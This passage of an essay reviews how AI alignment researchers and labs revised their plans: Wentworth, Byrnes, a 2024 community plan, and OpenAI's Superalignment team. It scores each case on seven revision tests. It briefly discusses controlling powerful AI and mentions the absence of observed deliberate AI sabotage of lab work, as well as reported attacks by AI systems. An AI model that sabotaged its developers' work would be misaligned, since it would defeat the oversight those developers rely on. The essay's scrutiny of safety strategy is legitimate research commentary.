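| Algorithms | Efficient ways to extract abstractions, ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022 | How to work out high-level laws efficiently is still an open problem |
| Theory | A workable paradigm, with a roadmap and tools, in about five years | One "major foothold", with the search for the next one "wide open" |
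| Final step | An AI that learns human values | Find a good target among an AI's own concepts and point the AI at it |
| Odds of success | Better than 50 percent | No figure |
| When to change strategy | When AGI is 18 to 24 months away | Stay with foundational work until "very late in the game" |

The starting point is a mathematical concept called natural latents. Roughly, a natural latent is information that you can get from any of many parts of a system and that explains how those parts are related. For example, you can learn a gas's temperature from any small region of it. Wentworth and his collaborators focused mainly on natural latents in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 they turned to the problems natural latents don't solve, such as how to represent that information. They are also looking for concepts that different neural networks learn in common. They still believe that theory has to come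 first and that abstraction is the bottleneck.

In the comments, a reader wrote that "it does not look to me like you are making much progress" compared with how close Wentworth had said he was. The reader thought Wentworth was jumping from a few examples to a general theory, but said they had not followed the work in detail since the summer of 2024. Another commenter agreed that Wentworth was mostly understanding "extremely toy cases" a bit better. One commenter with similar doubts still ranked him third among all writers on the philosophy of alignment.

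There are good reasons for his patience. Basic theories can take decades, the work needs few people, and he can check his mathematics along the way against gases and other ordinary systems. But a theory of abstraction could pass those checks and still arrive too late or fail to help align an AI. In 2021 he named the approach of AGI as the trigger for a major change of strategy, so slow progress alone would not lead to one.

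Suppose a reader in 2021 gave the plan an even chance of being sound. The reader expected a 60 percent chance of a workable paradigm within four years if the plan was sound, and a 5 percent chance of something that looked like one if it wasn't. Four years without a paradigm should lower the reader's confidence in the plan to about 30 percent. That could easily be enough to justify continuing, but Wentworth's own confidence should have fallen too, and the 2025 update doesn't say whether it did.

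His stability therefore seems to reflect both reasonable patience with the research and weak testing of the plan. He called the five-year forecast a "crucial load-bearing part of my model", and the forecast period ends around the end of 2026. His next update would be a good place to score it.

### Byrnes's yearly reviews

Steven Byrnes studies how to align a future AI that learns the way the human brain does. He worked mostly on neuroscience in 2024 and planned to apply what he had learned to alignment in 2025. He did so, and in *My AGI safety research* (2025) he compares the work to "laboriously wading through mud".

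Since at least 2022 he had considered two kinds of solution: planting good desires in an AI directly, and giving it a reward function modeled on human social instincts. He now thinks both have severe problems that may not be solvable. His main worry about the second is that human instincts may produce decent behavior only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among other people of roughly equal power, and an advanced AI might do neither.

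Byrnes's revision is clearer than any in Wentworth's 2025 update because he names an assumption he has come to doubt. He also links to corrections of his older posts and says he gave up on a planned essay about worlds with many competing AIs. In 2026, as in 2025, he plans to make progress on the problem or toward a proof that it has no solution. He set no deadline, but he does count a negative answer as a result.

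His choice of problem also depends partly on a guess that language models will stop improving before they reach AGI, though he doesn't say when. Rapid progress in 2026 counts against the guess. He also argues, independently of the guess, that few people are preparing for brain-like AI and somebody should, in case it comes first.

### A review of the 2024 community plan

The first part of *Have we already lost?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, reviews the plan that, as its writer understood it, much of the AI safety community had been following two years earlier. It describes three steps: gain time, get useful research out of AI systems that are powerful but still controllable, and use that research to make more advanced AI go well. To gain time, the community relied largely on AI companies' promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. The last step got the least attention,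 and many people hoped to "wing it".

The writer lists four main assumptions but doesn't grade them one by one. The evidence in the series bears on them roughly as follows:

| Assumption in 2024 | What the writer reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nobody can halt AI soon, but companies and governments might accept conditional commitments | Many of the policy plans failed, and politics in the United States and abroad had become much less favorable |
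| People can't solve alignment in time without help from AI | AI progress was faster than expected, and some of the most ambitious research had not paid off |
| Imperfect methods can get useful work out of fairly weak AI | These methods had worked on more capable models than some people expected |
| Researchers can specify the problems well enough to hand them to AI | No clear verdict |

The writer says the community put a lot of effort into the plan, so the failure of the first step looks more like theory failure than implementation failure. People had wrongly expected the commitments to gain much time. A change of government also made the politics harder, though a plan that depends on political support should allow for elections.

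The third part of *Have we already lost?* gives reasons for optimism. Anthropic had caught up with its rivals despite having less computing power. Most of the safety teams and government institutes from 2024 still existed, and nobody had seen AI models deliberately sabotage a laboratory's work. One commenter replied that the last observation was also consistent with a well-known forecast in which the trouble starts later. If so, it is weak evidence for either forecast over the other. The attacks by AI systems that Anthropic's interpretability team cited later that year also undercut it.

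A commenter on the first part objected that this had been "the Constellation Plan", not the plan of the whole field. Constellation is a research center in Berkeley that hosts many AI safety groups. The commenter said that Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had worked to keep other plans alive. In 2024 MIRI was campaigning for the halt that the "Constellation Plan" assumed was infeasible, so evidence that a halt had become more likely would have counted for MIRI's plan and against the "Constellation Plan".

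Another weakness of the review is that its author wrote down the plan in 2026, after seeing how it had gone. Someone recalling a plan two years later can easily leave out the assumptions that now look foolish. The author does admit to having been naive about policy, which is some evidence of candor.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and publicly promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power. Less than a year later, OpenAI had disbanded the team. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had both resigned, and that OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research teams, a change that had begun weeks earlier.

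In a thread quoted by Lawfare, Leike said the team had been "struggling for compute". Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never got close to the promised 20 percent, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. If they are right, this was an implementation failure, and the team's closure is almost no evidence about whether its research plan would have worked.

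No public review seems to have followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike with a long statement that The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* calls "ultimately vague". Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists several safety teams at OpenAI but no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI later disbanded that seven-person team too, but its job was to promote the company's mission.

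OpenAI may have had good reasons for the reorganization. Researchers who work alongside the people building a model may influence it more than a separate team could. But if OpenAI expected that benefit, it could have said what the integrated teams would achieve that Superalignment had not, and by when.

### Comparing the records

The table below applies the seven tests for a disciplined revision to each case, including DeepMind's. "No" means that the group or person probably didn't take the step, given how much they publish. "Not public" means that they may have taken it privately.

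| Case | Dated earlier version | Said what would count against it | Evidence for the change | Named the changed assumption | Considered rivals | New version can fail | Money or staff moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2017 to 2023 | Yes | Not public | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Wentworth, 2021 to 2025 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Byrnes, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
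| Review of the 2024 plan | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Left to a later post | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's Superalignment | Yes | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Partly |
| DeepMind's interpretability team | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Probably |

These are judgments, and someone else could reasonably move several of them by one grade. Wentworth's row is the hardest to fill in because he mostly kept his plan and so had few changes to justify. His two "no" entries refer only to his 2025 update, where he doesn't explain why the final step differs from the 2021 version or discuss why progress has been slower than he forecast. For Byrnes, "money or staff" means his own time, which he moved from neuroscience to alignment.

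The second column is the weakest. None of the six has a clear "yes" for saying in advance what would count against the plan. Outsiders can't tell whether MIRI and OpenAI set no criterion or set one and didn't publish it. This affects what to ask of them, because a group without a criterion needs to write one, while a group with a private one could disclose it or at least have an outsider confirm that it existed before the results came in.

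Wentworth has two "no" entries because he published forecasts that others could compare with the results. A company that publishes none can't get a "no", so the entries don't show that he revises his plans less carefully than OpenAI does.

The sample also favors people who write in public. Arb Research's survey has the same problem, since Arb says it mostly captures work that is easy to write up as a paper. Suppose one alignment group in five revises its plans well, and half of those groups publish an account of it, compared with one in ten of the rest. More than half of the published accounts would then come from groups that revise well (0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 56 percent), and a reader who saw only those accounts would think good revision was far more common than it is. The bias could instead make the field look worse than it is, if the most careful groups work on sensitive topics and don't publish.

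Funders are in a better position than readers to find out why a project failed. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, the year the research push failed. A funder of that size can ask for a private account of the failure before it makes the next grant. It could also publish a short statement saying whether it had read such an account, whether the grantee had set a criterion for failure in advance, and which explanation it found most convincing.
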